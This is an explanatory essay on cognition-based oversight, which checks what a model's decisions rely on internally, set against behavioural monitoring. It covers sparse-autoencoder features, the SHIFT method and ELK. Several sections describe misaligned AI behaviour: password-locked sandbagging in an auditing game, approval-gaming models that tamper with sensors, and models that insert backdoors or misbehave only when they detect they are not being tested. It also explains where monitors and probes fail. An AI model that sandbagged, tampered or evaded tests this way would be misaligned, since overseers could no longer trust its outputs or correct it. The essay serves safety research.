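# Cognition-based oversight: checking what a model's decisions rely on, compared with monitoring its behaviour

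## What it means to judge a model by its internal workings

Cognition-based oversight is the practice of judging an AI model not only by whether its outputs look right, but also by how it reaches them, which the overseer reads from the numbers inside the model. For example, two classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) might read short professional biographies and label each person a nurse or a professor, one based on the person's work and the other on whether the person is a man or a woman. If all the professors in the sample are men and all the nurses are women, the classifiers agree on every biography, so scoring their answers on that sample can't reveal which one relies on gender.

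Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) created this situation on purpose in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They kept only the male professors and female nurses from a public collection of biographies, and called this the ambiguous set. They then used it to train a classifier that runs on top of Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million parameters, and the classifier learned mostly gender. Such a classifier is a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault so that they can try out detection methods on it. (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), uses the term in a sense closer to biology, for a standard specimen that everyone in a field studies.) *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this test to compare methods for finding the gender signal.

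### Watching behaviour, and what else there is to watch

Behavioural monitoring means judging a model by its answers, written reasoning, or actions. In the simplest case, an overseer reads the answers and actions. For example, a reviewer might go through code the model wrote, or a second model might scan every command an agent runs. The overseer can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A person or model that reads any of this and flags problems is an output monitor. Another option is to run behavioural tests, which put the model in a chosen situation, such as a task with an easy way to cheat, to see what it does. These methods are all black-box because they don't need access to the model's activations or weights, which white-box methods require.

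Sharkey and colleagues note that the field relies on black-box evaluations to understand what models can do, and they list behaviours that such evaluations can miss. A model may deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities, or tailor its answers to what the user already believes. In both cases the outputs can look ordinary.

The term "cognition-based oversight" comes from *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (Marks, 2024), an April 2024 post by the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks. He proposed evaluating models by whether they are "performing intended cognition, instead of whether they have intended input/output behavior". "Cognition" here means the computation between input and output, and does not imply that models have minds. "Intended" matters more, because it presupposes that someone has a view of how the task should be done.

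Marks contrasts cognition-based oversight with two other kinds, both of which try to get more informative outputs from the model. Suppose a person wants to know whether a program has a security hole. In justification-based oversight, two models might debate the point while the person judges from the transcript. In process-based oversight, the model breaks its analysis into steps and the person verifies each one. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* illustrates this process-based approach with the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan, although they had no record of earlier identical launches. In cognition-based oversight, the person would examine the model's activations while it answers, and check whether its verdict depends on the code or on something else, such as what the reviewer is likely to approve of.

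Like cognition-based oversight, process-based oversight is concerned with how a model reaches an answer, but the steps it verifies are text. If each step is a separate call to a model that receives only the previous step's written result, then that text is how one step affects the next. Even then, the text doesn't show what happens within a step.

Marks thought debate and step-checking were promising and might be sufficient in practice, and he did not present his proposal as a replacement for them. He reached his own definition by assuming the worst case, in which an overseer cannot tell a good model from a bad one by its outputs at all. A commenter on the post objected to his classifying this as "scalable oversight", the study of how to judge outputs that are hard for people to judge. The commenter argued that judging one action is a different problem from finding out whether a model would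 act badly in some situation nobody has examined. Marks mostly conceded the point about the term. He also described how an internal check could help with single actions. For example, if a model that guards a building seems to be processing one camera in an odd way, a person can check that camera for tampering.

### Activations, layers and features

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the lists, mixing in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, at one layer and one token. Marks and colleagues built their classifier by taking activations from near the end of the stack and adding a simple final step that turns them into a label.

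Single numbers in an activation are mostly hard to interpret, because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that stand for something a person can name, such as "female name". The further an activation extends along a direction, the more strongly that feature is present. A text that involves two concepts produces an activation that is roughly the sum of their directions. There can be far more features than numbers in the activation, provided only a few features are active at once.

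Marks and colleagues find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the activation, each v is a feature's direction, each f is how strongly that feature is active (zero for most features), b is a constant, and ε is the part of x that the sum doesn't capture. Marks and colleagues' autoencoders learn 64 times as many features as an activation has numbers, and ε still accounts for 1–15% of the variance in x. A decision could depend on something in ε that an overseer can't see by inspecting the features. Marks and colleagues therefore keep ε in the analysis as a separate component, so they can at least measure how much a decision depends on it.

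The idea that features are directions is a working hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version, that some concepts are directions, from a strong version, that all are. The weak version has good support, but the strong version is false for at least some models. They add that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature. The notion is still useful in practice, but when an internal check finds no problems, that result covers only what the chosen features can express.

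### Representing something and relying on it

The two classifiers in the opening case can share one language model, so that both have the person's gender and profession in their activations. They differ in which of the two the label depends on. A model represents something if an observer could recover it from the activations, and relies on it if changing it inside the model would change the output.

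Cognition-based oversight is after reliance, and the standard way to measure it is to intervene. Marks and colleagues give an example from grammar. Feed a model "The teacher" and record how much more probable it makes "are" than "is" as the next word; call this measure m. Then run the same input again, but force one component a of the model to the value it takes on "The teachers". The effect of that component is

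m("The teacher", with a forced to its plural value) − m("The teacher")

A large effect means that this component influences the choice of verb. Where no natural partner input exists, researchers set the component to zero and measure the change. Setting a feature to zero or to its average is called ablation.

Showing that a model represents a concept is much easier than showing that it relies on the concept, and it is easy to mistake representation for reliance. Researchers usually test for representation with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so its success does not show that the model uses the concept.

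In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek analyse 200 pieces of code for security holes. They then fed the model's reasoning back to it and trained probes to tell from its activations whether that reasoning contained particular steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random case with the property above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes may simply have picked up what the model had just read.

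Li and colleagues replaced the part of the activation along one probe's direction with its average, which changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Doing the same to random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts, so a fair share of the 15 changes probably came from disturbing the model at all. The result is some evidence that the model relies on the probe's direction, but it is thin (p = 0.051) and much weaker than the probe scores alone would suggest.

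### What makes a feature undesirable

A feature is undesirable when a model's decision depends on it but the task gives no reason to use it. For example, a gender feature is harmless when the model has to choose between "his" and "her", but undesirable when it has to name someone's profession. The same direction represents gender in both cases, so an overseer can't tell whether the feature is undesirable by measuring the direction alone, and must also consider what the task requires.

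Marks and colleagues judged their classifier's features by hand. For each feature that mattered to the classifier, they looked at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. One feature responds to female names, so it is easy to judge. Another has no clear pattern in what activates it, but it makes "himself", "beard" and "bald" more likely. They used human judgement because a signal can be unintended and still predict well. In the ambiguous set, gender predicts the label perfectly, so statistics on that set could not identify it as the wrong signal to use.

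It also matters which part of the decision a feature affects. Another commenter on Marks's post gave the example of a feature for how smart the person asking a question is. Using this feature to choose suitable wording is considerate, but an overseer should worry if the model uses it to decide which answer to give.

The judgement can also be too hard to make. Marks gives the example of a model with one feature for "true" and another for "true according to smart humans". The two are active together on every statement a person can check, so people cannot tell them apart by inspecting the texts that activate them. He feared that in cases like this his method replaces a hard question about models with an equally hard one about features. He therefore recommended starting with cases where suspicious features should be easy to recognise, such as a model that always relies on the camera when deciding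 whether a diamond is safe.

### Where the chain of thought belongs

A chain of thought is text that the model outputs, so reading it is behavioural monitoring. People often discuss it as if it were the computation itself. Li and colleagues cite a survey by Barez and colleagues in which roughly a quarter of the papers on chain of thought treated the written reasoning as evidence that the model was interpretable. To keep the objects apart, they divide what an overseer might have access to into tiers, in order of closeness to the computation:

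- Tier I is the internal computation: activations, features, and the causal paths through them.
- Tier II is the raw reasoning trace, the words the model generates before its answer.
- Tier III is a processed trace, such as a summary that a provider releases in place of the original.
- Tier IV is the explanation that users see in the finished product.

Cognition-based oversight works at Tier I. Each step away from Tier I can lose information a monitor needs or add something misleading. For example, a provider's summary of a raw trace may omit the hedging and backtracking, and so make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

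There is a decent case for treating Tier II as more than ordinary output. A model reads its own reasoning as it writes, so the text affects later computation, and on a task too hard to do without writing anything down, the model may do part of the reasoning in the text itself. Even then, a monitor sees only what the words mean to a reader. It takes an experiment to find out whether the model used them in line with that meaning to produce the answer.

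A second study by Li and colleagues shows that a monitor can do well without settling what a model's decisions rely on. They added to factual questions a line in which an expert endorses a wrong option, and the DeepSeek model often switched to that option. An output monitor that saw the question, the reasoning, the answer and the correct answer correctly separated 11 cases in which the hint had changed the answer from 11 in which it had not. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a detector flags, was 0 out of 11. (With only 11 harmless cases, a true rate as high as 24% would still produce no false positives about one time in twenty.) But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the result is no evidence that the reasoning text helped. Tier I access did not provide an explanation either. Seven attempts to find a compact place in the model responsible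 for the switch all failed. The effect may be spread widely through the network, or the methods may be too weak to find its source.

### Where the idea came from

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the problem before it had its current name. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The AI can predict what the camera will show after any plan, including plans that tamper with the camera. The goal is to add a "reporter", a part that uses what the AI has already worked out to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter only on situations they understand, and two very different reporters would pass that training equally well. A "direct translator" reports what the AI's internal picture contains, while a "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video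 would believe. If the people who label the training data ever make a mistake, training will even favour the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, described the core difficulty in its announcement as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger raised a related concern about safety testing. He thought behavioural tests were likely fine for measuring what a model can do, but probably not enough for judging its alignment without mechanistic, "understanding-based" evaluations, because a deceptive model could easily act well during the test. The understanding-based evaluations would assess how well the developer understood what sort of model training had produced and why. He left open how the developer should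 get that understanding, and would accept methods other than interpretability.

In 2024, Marks narrowed the idea of judging a model by its internal workings to finding out what a decision relies on and judging whether it should rely on that. A researcher can try this on a small model in an afternoon by reading its features. Marks also saw that interpreting features by the texts that activate them still means judging by inputs and outputs, only those of the model's components instead of the whole model. ARC has since taken a stricter position and does not trust the input-output behaviour of components either. Its researchers also reject declaring a model safe by checking one neuron at a time, because they think deception, like the rest of cognition, would lie in how the components interact.

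## Deciding whether a model's outputs can settle the question

Reading a model's activations takes work, and the results can be hard to interpret, so an overseer should first check whether the outputs alone can answer the question. The overseer writes down two hypotheses about the model, one favourable and one unfavourable, in enough detail that each predicts particular outputs. The overseer then works out which inputs would make the predictions differ, and asks whether it is possible to obtain such inputs and tell which output is right. If so, testing the model's behaviour is usually better than reading its activations.

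The classifier that sorts professors from nurses might rely on a person's work, as intended, or on their gender. These two hypotheses predict different labels for female professors and male nurses. Biographies of such people are easy to find, and anyone who reads one can tell whether the label is right, so ordinarily nobody would need to look inside this classifier. Marks and colleagues made the problem hard by withholding those biographies.

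In a later essay on which problems interpretability researchers should work on, Marks sums up the case for behavioural methods with the slogan "If you can behaviorally observe the problem, you can fix the problem." Ordinary machine learning needs a supply of inputs and a way to score the model's responses, such as labels, expert demonstrations or a grader. Given both, training is very good at producing a model that scores well. People can easily provoke and recognise faults like sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or weakness against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), so Marks expects ordinary training to work better on them than internal methods. Even when good data is scarce, he recommends trying harder to get it before turning to a model's internals.

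Sometimes the inputs exist but are too hard to obtain. Marks gives the example of a classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, where all the images of sick patients come from one hospital and all those of healthy patients come from another. The classifier may learn to tell the hospitals apart. A doctor could easily judge its answers on sick patients from the second hospital, but collecting those images might mean moving sick people between hospitals.

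The slogan also covers only the faults that somebody can observe. If developers train away every case of flattery that their reviewers notice, the model may still flatter in ways the reviewers miss. For the same reason, bad behaviour is stronger evidence than good behaviour. Redwood Research, in *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, considers a developer who wants to know whether a model is scheming, meaning that it pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Code that is clearly an attempt to add security holes is evidence of misalignment, even if some safeguard would have made the holes harmless. Clean code is much weaker evidence, since a schemer might write it too. Redwood Research treats the decision as a classification problem in which the developer may deploy a schemer or be unable to deploy a harmless model.

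### Four ways for behaviour to mislead

The safety case for internal checks depends on situations in which an overseer can't obtain the inputs that would settle the question or can't judge the outputs. The four main situations probably all get worse as models become more capable.

**The outputs are too hard to judge.** A reviewer can check a short function by reading it, but might not be able to tell whether a large program has a subtle security hole. The overseer can run a good and a bad model on inputs where their answers differ, but doesn't know which answer is correct. The more a model's abilities exceed those of its evaluators, the more of its useful work is too hard for them to judge.

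**The model games approval.** Developers want good outcomes, but they can mostly reward only what evaluators approve of. A model that has learned to seek approval will do good work when that is the easiest way to get it, and will cover up failures when that is easier. The Alignment Research Center warns in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* that if tampering with sensors is easier than achieving the goal, developers may inadvertently build powerful systems that find creative ways to tamper. Tampering is more likely to be easier when the goal is harder or the model is better at tampering. In 2024 Marks thought models of this kind were plausible enough to pose a 5–10% chance of existential risk, though he was not claiming that anyone had yet seen one.

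**The model behaves well only under test.** Marks's example is a model that writes secure code when it expects a close audit and otherwise inserts subtle backdoors. Testers can try to convince such a model that nobody is watching, but it may misbehave only after seeing evidence they can't fake. The traditional example is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Nobody is known to have factored it, so seeing its factors would suggest to the model that it is far in the future. A more capable model can detect fainter signs of a test and plan around them better.

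**The failures are too rare to sample.** If *n* independent tests turn up no failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that handles ten million requests a day would fail 3,000 times a day. More testing helps here, unlike in the other three cases. But as developers give models larger tasks, each test costs more, and they need more tests because each failure can do more damage.

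Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formally analyses models that behave well only when tested. He assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour on a finite set of interactions, that models can respond to signs of being evaluated, and that two possible models behave identically throughout the evaluation but differently elsewhere. He then proves that no behavioural test confined to those interactions can tell the two apart. The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that such a pair exists. The theorem does not show that training is likely to produce the bad member of the pair, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. It does show that collecting more data of the same kind, a common response, would not distinguish the two models.

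He illustrates this with a toy world in which an agent must cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids lava everywhere, another needs the guardrails to find its way, and a third takes a risky shortcut whenever guardrails are scarce. The tester can't tell these agents apart using layouts with guardrails, however many there are, but a few layouts without guardrails would expose the second and third agents. So the practical difficulty is thinking of the cue the model is using and removing it.

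Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between testing and deployment. Let R be which of the two the model is in, each with probability one half, and let Z be everything the model can observe. Then

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

V is the largest difference in the probability of any action, or set of actions, between testing and deployment. I(Z; R), the mutual information, measures how much the observations reveal about which setting the model is in. If the settings look exactly alike, I is zero and the model has to behave the same in both. The result supports making tests realistic, but only very realistic tests guarantee similar behaviour. If the model could be certain of the setting, I would be 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If the observations carry only 3% of that, about 0.02, the formula still allows a difference of up to 20 percentage points.

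### Discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers

To study these failures without arguing about how good human judges are, Marks assumed the worst and made it exact. He also limited the problem to classifiers, because two classifiers can give precisely the same outputs, whereas two chatbots almost never do. He called the resulting problem "discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers". It has three ingredients:

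- a task described in words, which fixes a distribution D of inputs x with correct labels y
- an ambiguous set Dₐ, which is a part of D
- two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, such that C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in Dₐ, while C₁ is more accurate than C₂ on D as a whole

The overseer gets samples from Dₐ and has to work out which classifier is more accurate on D. The overseer may read the classifiers' activations and use any available unlabelled text, but gets no labelled examples on which the classifiers disagree.

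It is easy to see why that restriction matters. Let p be the share of D that lies outside the ambiguous set, and let a₁ and a₂ be the two classifiers' accuracies on that share. On the ambiguous set their accuracies are equal and cancel, so

accuracy of C₁ on D − accuracy of C₂ on D = p · (a₁ − a₂)

The overseer only wants to know a₁ − a₂, and scores on the ambiguous set contain no information about it. With enough labelled examples from outside the set, the overseer could solve this problem by counting correct answers to estimate a₁ and a₂.

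Marks distinguishes two versions of the problem. In the hard version, the overseer has no classification data from outside the ambiguous set. In the relaxed version, the overseer has inputs from outside it but no labels, so it can see where the classifiers disagree without knowing which is right. Those disagreements show which inputs to compare in an internal check. Redwood Research's benchmark for measurement tampering uses the relaxed version. Marks preferred progress on the hard version because he doubted that overseers would always have many such inputs.

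It can be unclear which version an experiment belongs to. In the biography experiment, Marks and colleagues removed the gender signal with SHIFT, a method that uses features learned from a large body of general text. A commenter pointed out that this text must contain female professors and male nurses, and that people interpret the features partly by looking at such examples, so the experiment seemed closer to the relaxed version. Marks replied that biographies from the ambiguous set would probably have been enough, because a person who sees a feature respond only to female pronouns will conclude that it represents gender. The ambiguous set can't rule out that the feature responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but that would be a strange thing for a model to learn. He accepted that such alternatives might be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviour.

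In Marks's formal problem, the overseer also has a good classifier to compare with the bad one, which is usually missing in real cases. The biography experiment had only one classifier, and he expects this to make the task harder.

### Truth, and what smart people believe

In the first of Marks's two main examples, the task is to label factual statements as true or false. The ambiguous set contains the statements that smart people can judge reliably, such as "Paris is the capital of France". C₁ gives the best guess of a model that is smarter than any human, and C₂ gives the best guess of a smart human. They agree about Paris but might disagree about a statement like "no input makes this program return a password" if the program is complicated enough.

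Anyone can write down a hard statement on which the two classifiers might differ, but the overseer lacks a label known to be correct. If the overseer asks smart people to label the hard statements, they will give their best guesses, which are exactly what C₂ outputs. C₂ would then get a perfect score, and C₁ would be marked wrong every time it was right and the people were wrong. Collecting more human labels in this example would therefore make the overseer more confident in the wrong classifier.

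Christiano and colleagues described this same problem with their direct translator and human simulator. Marks's version leaves out how to train the translator and is only about how to recognise it.

### The vault and its cameras

The other example is about measurements. Each input describes a vault, giving sensor readings, the actions the vault's AI plans to take, and whether the diamond appears on camera. The correct label is whether the diamond is actually there. The ambiguous set contains all the cases in which the camera is right. C₁ predicts whether the diamond is there, and C₂ predicts whether it appears on camera. Their predictions differ if, for example, a thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera an old recording.

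Here an overseer can sometimes get the missing label by sending someone to open the vault. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center, discusses a cheaper behavioural remedy, which is to install a second set of sensors that the model never has to predict, such as extra cameras, microphones or seismographs. The second set might catch a model that has only learned to fool the first. Covert tampering might also share steps with cruder tampering that people can see, so an overseer could learn to recognise it from the crude cases. The post describes situations in which such strategies would fail, but claims only that these are possible, not that they are likely. Extra sensors are clearly worth having, but a model that can predict what every sensor will show could plan around all of them.

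An internal check would instead depend on why the diamond appears on camera. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center proposes finding the normal reason on a set of cases without tampering, then testing whether the same reason explains the prediction in each new case. If the diamond still appears on camera for the normal reason after a robber acts, it seems plausible to define the robber's action as not stealing the diamond.

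Marks considers the vault example more promising for interpretability than the truth example. C₂'s output in the vault example depends on the cameras for every input, so an overseer knows what to look for. In the truth example, C₂'s suspicious feature is "true according to smart humans", which is much harder to tell apart from "true".

### Whether this is scalable oversight

Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, objected in a comment to Marks's use of "scalable oversight", though he liked the research direction and agreed with nearly all of the post. He uses the term only for judging the actions in front of the overseer. He treats failures that may come later, because circumstances change or because the failure is rare, as a separate problem. He argued that under Marks's broader usage, solving scalable oversight would be enough to solve the whole safety problem, and the term would no longer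 refer to anything specific. He suggested that Marks instead say he was studying the special case in which nobody has an example of the two models behaving differently.

Marks conceded the point about wording but defended the connection. He was thinking mainly about models that game approval. Such a model already produces some bad outputs that people don't notice, which is an oversight problem in Shlegeris's sense. Marks had also found that many researchers assume interpretability is useful only for catching deceptive models and are surprised to hear that it might help people judge outputs.

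Shlegeris seems right about the word. His distinction is also useful in practice, because the two problems require different things of an internal check. If the worry is about a model's present actions, the check only has to point a reviewer to the suspicious ones, as in Marks's case of the oddly processed camera. But there is no suspicious action to review when the worry is about what the model would do in some future situation, so the check alone has to support a verdict on the model.

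### How close to identical real models get

Marks concedes that for most models it is unrealistic to assume that two behave identically. He intends the assumption to stand in for limits on people's ability to judge outputs. The practical question is whether two models can behave so similarly that a competent team looking for the difference cannot find it.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest to detect sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their true ability unless the input contained a password, and a blue team had to identify those two. The red team made one of them, called Cedar, by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to match the probabilities that an 8-billion-parameter model gives to every possible next token. One test question asked for the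 number of musical instruments in a list. With the password, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11. Without it, Cedar answered 8, which looks like an honest mistake by a weak model, although the small model itself answered 6.

The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes. They classified one of the five models correctly, and they were confident that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. They struggled partly because the red team had given two of the harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, which made them look suspicious. Deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but they also responded to the odd habits, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

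In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question raised its scores sharply, and the team now identified it. They still got only two of the five right. They ran out of time to train on some of the tests, and some harmless models also improved with training, so improvement did not prove that a model had sandbagged.

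This suggests that models don't have to be identical to defeat black-box methods, at least when someone builds them to do so. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform. A model that came to sandbag on its own might reveal this in its reasoning, or might resist training better. The study used only ten models, including those in a practice round, and one blue team, so it can't provide detection rates.

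The second phase also shows a way to tell two models apart that Marks's formal problem doesn't cover. Models that give the same outputs may respond differently to further training, and an overseer can observe that without interpreting any activations. But the overseer needs a correct answer to train on, so this can work for a question about musical instruments but not for a statement that nobody can judge.

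### What a transcript already settles

Even when outputs leave a question open, an internal monitor won't necessarily do better. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a single-author draft, offers a general argument about where it could. Let π be one run of a model, including its weights, its input and all the computation in between. Let A(π) be the set of all claims that are true of that run, and let X(π) be the part of the run that a monitor reads. If the monitor reads x, the claims that this settles are

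A_X(x) = ⋂ { A(π′) : X(π′) = x }

A claim is settled if it is true in every run that would have looked the same to the monitor. If it is true in one such run and false in another, no one can tell from x whether it is true.

Suppose one monitor reads the transcript and another reads both the transcript and the activations. The activations can only narrow down which runs are possible, so the second monitor can settle every claim the first can, and perhaps more. Any advantage it has is therefore on claims the transcript leaves open. For example, a transcript settles whether a user asked about trademark law, so activations add nothing on that question, but it doesn't settle what the model was planning. In the biography case, the text settles that a woman works as a nurse but not whether the classifier's label depended on her gender. The transcript leaves open most of the claims about reliance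 that cognition-based oversight is meant to check.

The argument holds only if the internal monitor also reads the transcript. A monitor that reads only activations may do worse than one that reads the transcript, because activations don't necessarily contain every detail of the text.

If the transcript settles every question in a test of an internal monitor, the test can't show an advantage for internal access even if there is one. Denamganaï's own experiment has this limitation. To avoid it, he proposes steering the model's internal state (adding a feature's direction to its activations) while keeping the transcript fixed. This deliberately makes behaviour identical across two different internal states, so a monitor that reads only the transcript has to guess between them. The researcher must check separately that the steering produced the intended state.

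Current internal monitors may not be able to answer a question even if an internal monitor could in principle. Denamganaï cites a benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, covering seven kinds of lie, in which every lie detector did worst on lies that the transcript alone could not reveal.

The argument also assumes that overseers can work out everything that follows from what they read, which real overseers can't do. A program's text determines whether it has a security hole, but a reviewer may study the text for a week and miss the hole. If the model that wrote the program has already represented the hole in its activations, reading those activations could save the reviewer the work. So an internal check can still be useful when the transcript contains the answer in principle but is too hard to judge.

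## Tracing which internal features a decision depends on

When an overseer can't tell from a classifier's outputs what it relies on, they can list the internal features that its labels depend on and judge whether each one should affect the labels. Marks and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2024, called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), and tested it on their classifier of professors and nurses. Other researchers have since automated the method, made it faster and run it on models over a hundred times larger, with mixed results.

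### The four steps of SHIFT

The overseer needs a trained classifier, its labelled training data, and sparse autoencoders for the language model underneath. The procedure is then:

1. Measure how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep the features that contribute more than some threshold.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and decide whether the task gives a reason to use it.
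3. Set the features that fail this test to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still at zero.

No step requires labelled examples on which a good classifier and a bad one would disagree, data that Marks's formal problem rules out. Nearly all earlier methods for removing an unwanted signal need some data in which that signal and the intended one predict different labels. The overseer also doesn't have to guess the unwanted signal beforehand, because it should appear among the features in step 1.

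In step 1, Marks and colleagues replace each activation x in the running model with the sparse autoencoder's sum for it, including ε, the part that the features don't capture. The sum equals x, so the output stays the same. But each feature's strength f is now a separate number in the computation that a researcher can change to see the effect.

The features themselves come out of a compromise. The autoencoders in the 2024 experiment learned to minimise

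‖x − x̂‖ + 0.1 · (|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

where x̂ is the sum without ε. The first term is small when the reconstruction is accurate. The second is small when few features are active, so training leaves most of them at zero on any given token. A weaker penalty would shrink ε, but more features would be active at once, and they would probably be harder to interpret. Pythia-70M needed 19 autoencoders, one for the input and three for each of its six layers, with over 600,000 features between them.

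### Measuring what one feature contributes

To score a feature, SHIFT uses the classifier's loss m = −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The indirect effect of a feature on one biography is

IE = m(with f set to 0) − m(with f unchanged)

If this is positive, the classifier does worse without the feature.

Computing this exactly takes a separate run for each feature and each biography, which is far too slow. A cheaper estimate multiplies the gradient, meaning how fast m changes when f changes slightly, by the full change in f:

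IE ≈ (∂m/∂f) · (0 − f)

A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all features at once. Researchers call this attribution patching. It assumes that m keeps changing at the same rate all the way to zero, which is often false. Integrated gradients, a more expensive estimate, averages the gradient over N points between zero and the feature's actual value, and multiplies that average by the change:

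IE ≈ (0 − f) · (1/N) · Σ ∂m/∂f, taken at 0, f/N, 2f/N, …, (N−1)f/N

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a classifier uses only two features, which in a biography of a female nurse have the values f₁ = 2 for female pronouns and f₂ = 1 for nursing words. The classifier computes a score s = 2f₁ + f₂ and gives "nurse" the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Here s = 5, so the probability is 0.993 and the loss is 0.0067. Setting the pronoun feature to zero lowers s to 1 and raises the loss to 0.3133, an exact effect of 0.3066. Setting the nursing feature to zero instead lowers s to 4 and raises the loss to 0.0181, an effect of 0.0114.

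| Feature | Exact effect | Gradient × change | Integrated gradients (N = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female pronouns | 0.3066 | 0.0268 | 0.3615 |
| Nursing words | 0.0114 | 0.0067 | 0.0120 |

The gradient estimate for the pronoun feature is too small by a factor of eleven. The classifier's confidence is already so high that a slight change in f₁ makes almost no difference, although removing f₁ makes a large one. The estimate still ranks the two features correctly, but the pronoun feature would be excluded at the threshold of 0.1 that Marks and colleagues used for the biographies. In their own tests, the gradient estimate was accurate for most features but too low in the earliest parts of the model. They therefore used integrated gradients with ten points, which was practical because the model was small.

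Even exact effects can mislead when several features carry the same signal. Suppose the pronoun feature were split into two, each contributing half as much to the score. Removing one would leave s at 3 and raise the loss by only 0.042, well below the threshold, while removing both would raise it by 0.3066 as before. An overseer who tested them one at a time would miss both. So a large indirect effect is good evidence that a model relies on a feature, but a small one is weak evidence that it doesn't.

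### The professors and the nurses

Marks and colleagues left Pythia-70M unchanged and trained only a linear layer on top of it, which labels a biography from the model's activations averaged over all the words. They trained this layer on the ambiguous set, then tested it on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

Step 1 produced 67 features. The researchers judged each one by hand, using passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, to see what activates it. They judged 55 irrelevant to the task. For example, they removed a feature that responds to female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words such as "husband" and "née", but kept one that responds to "RN" and "nurse".

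| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT, ablation only | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Best neurons to ablate, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Best features to ablate, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
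| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's label matches the person's gender, so a classifier that ignores gender should score 50% on the balanced set. The worst group is the one of the four that the classifier gets wrong most often. Ablation removed most of the dependence on gender, and retraining raised profession accuracy to that of a classifier trained on the balanced data.

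The retraining is risky because it uses the ambiguous set again, where gender still predicts every label. If enough gender information had survived the ablation, the classifier could have learned to use it again.

The concept bottleneck describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 words that should matter for the task, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a classifier on the 20 similarity scores. Nobody has to inspect features, but the method kept more of the gender signal, perhaps because a word like "nurse" has gender associations.

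Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT on neurons, the individual numbers in an activation, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They had asked people from an online community of machine learning researchers to rate how interpretable features and neurons were, from 0 to 100. The features that mattered most for the biographies averaged 81.5, and the corresponding neurons averaged 36.0. Even when they used gender labels from the balanced set to pick the 55 neurons most responsible for the gender signal, accuracy on profession after ablating them was only 75.5%. Picking 55 features in the same way gave no better accuracy on profession than judging features by hand, and clearly lower accuracy for the worst group.

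The result is impressive for a method that used no labels from the balanced set, but this is about the easiest case one could choose, with two professions and a signal that anyone can recognise. The people who judged the features had planted the signal themselves, so they knew what they might find. Marks himself called the interpretation task trivial here.

### What the features can miss or hide

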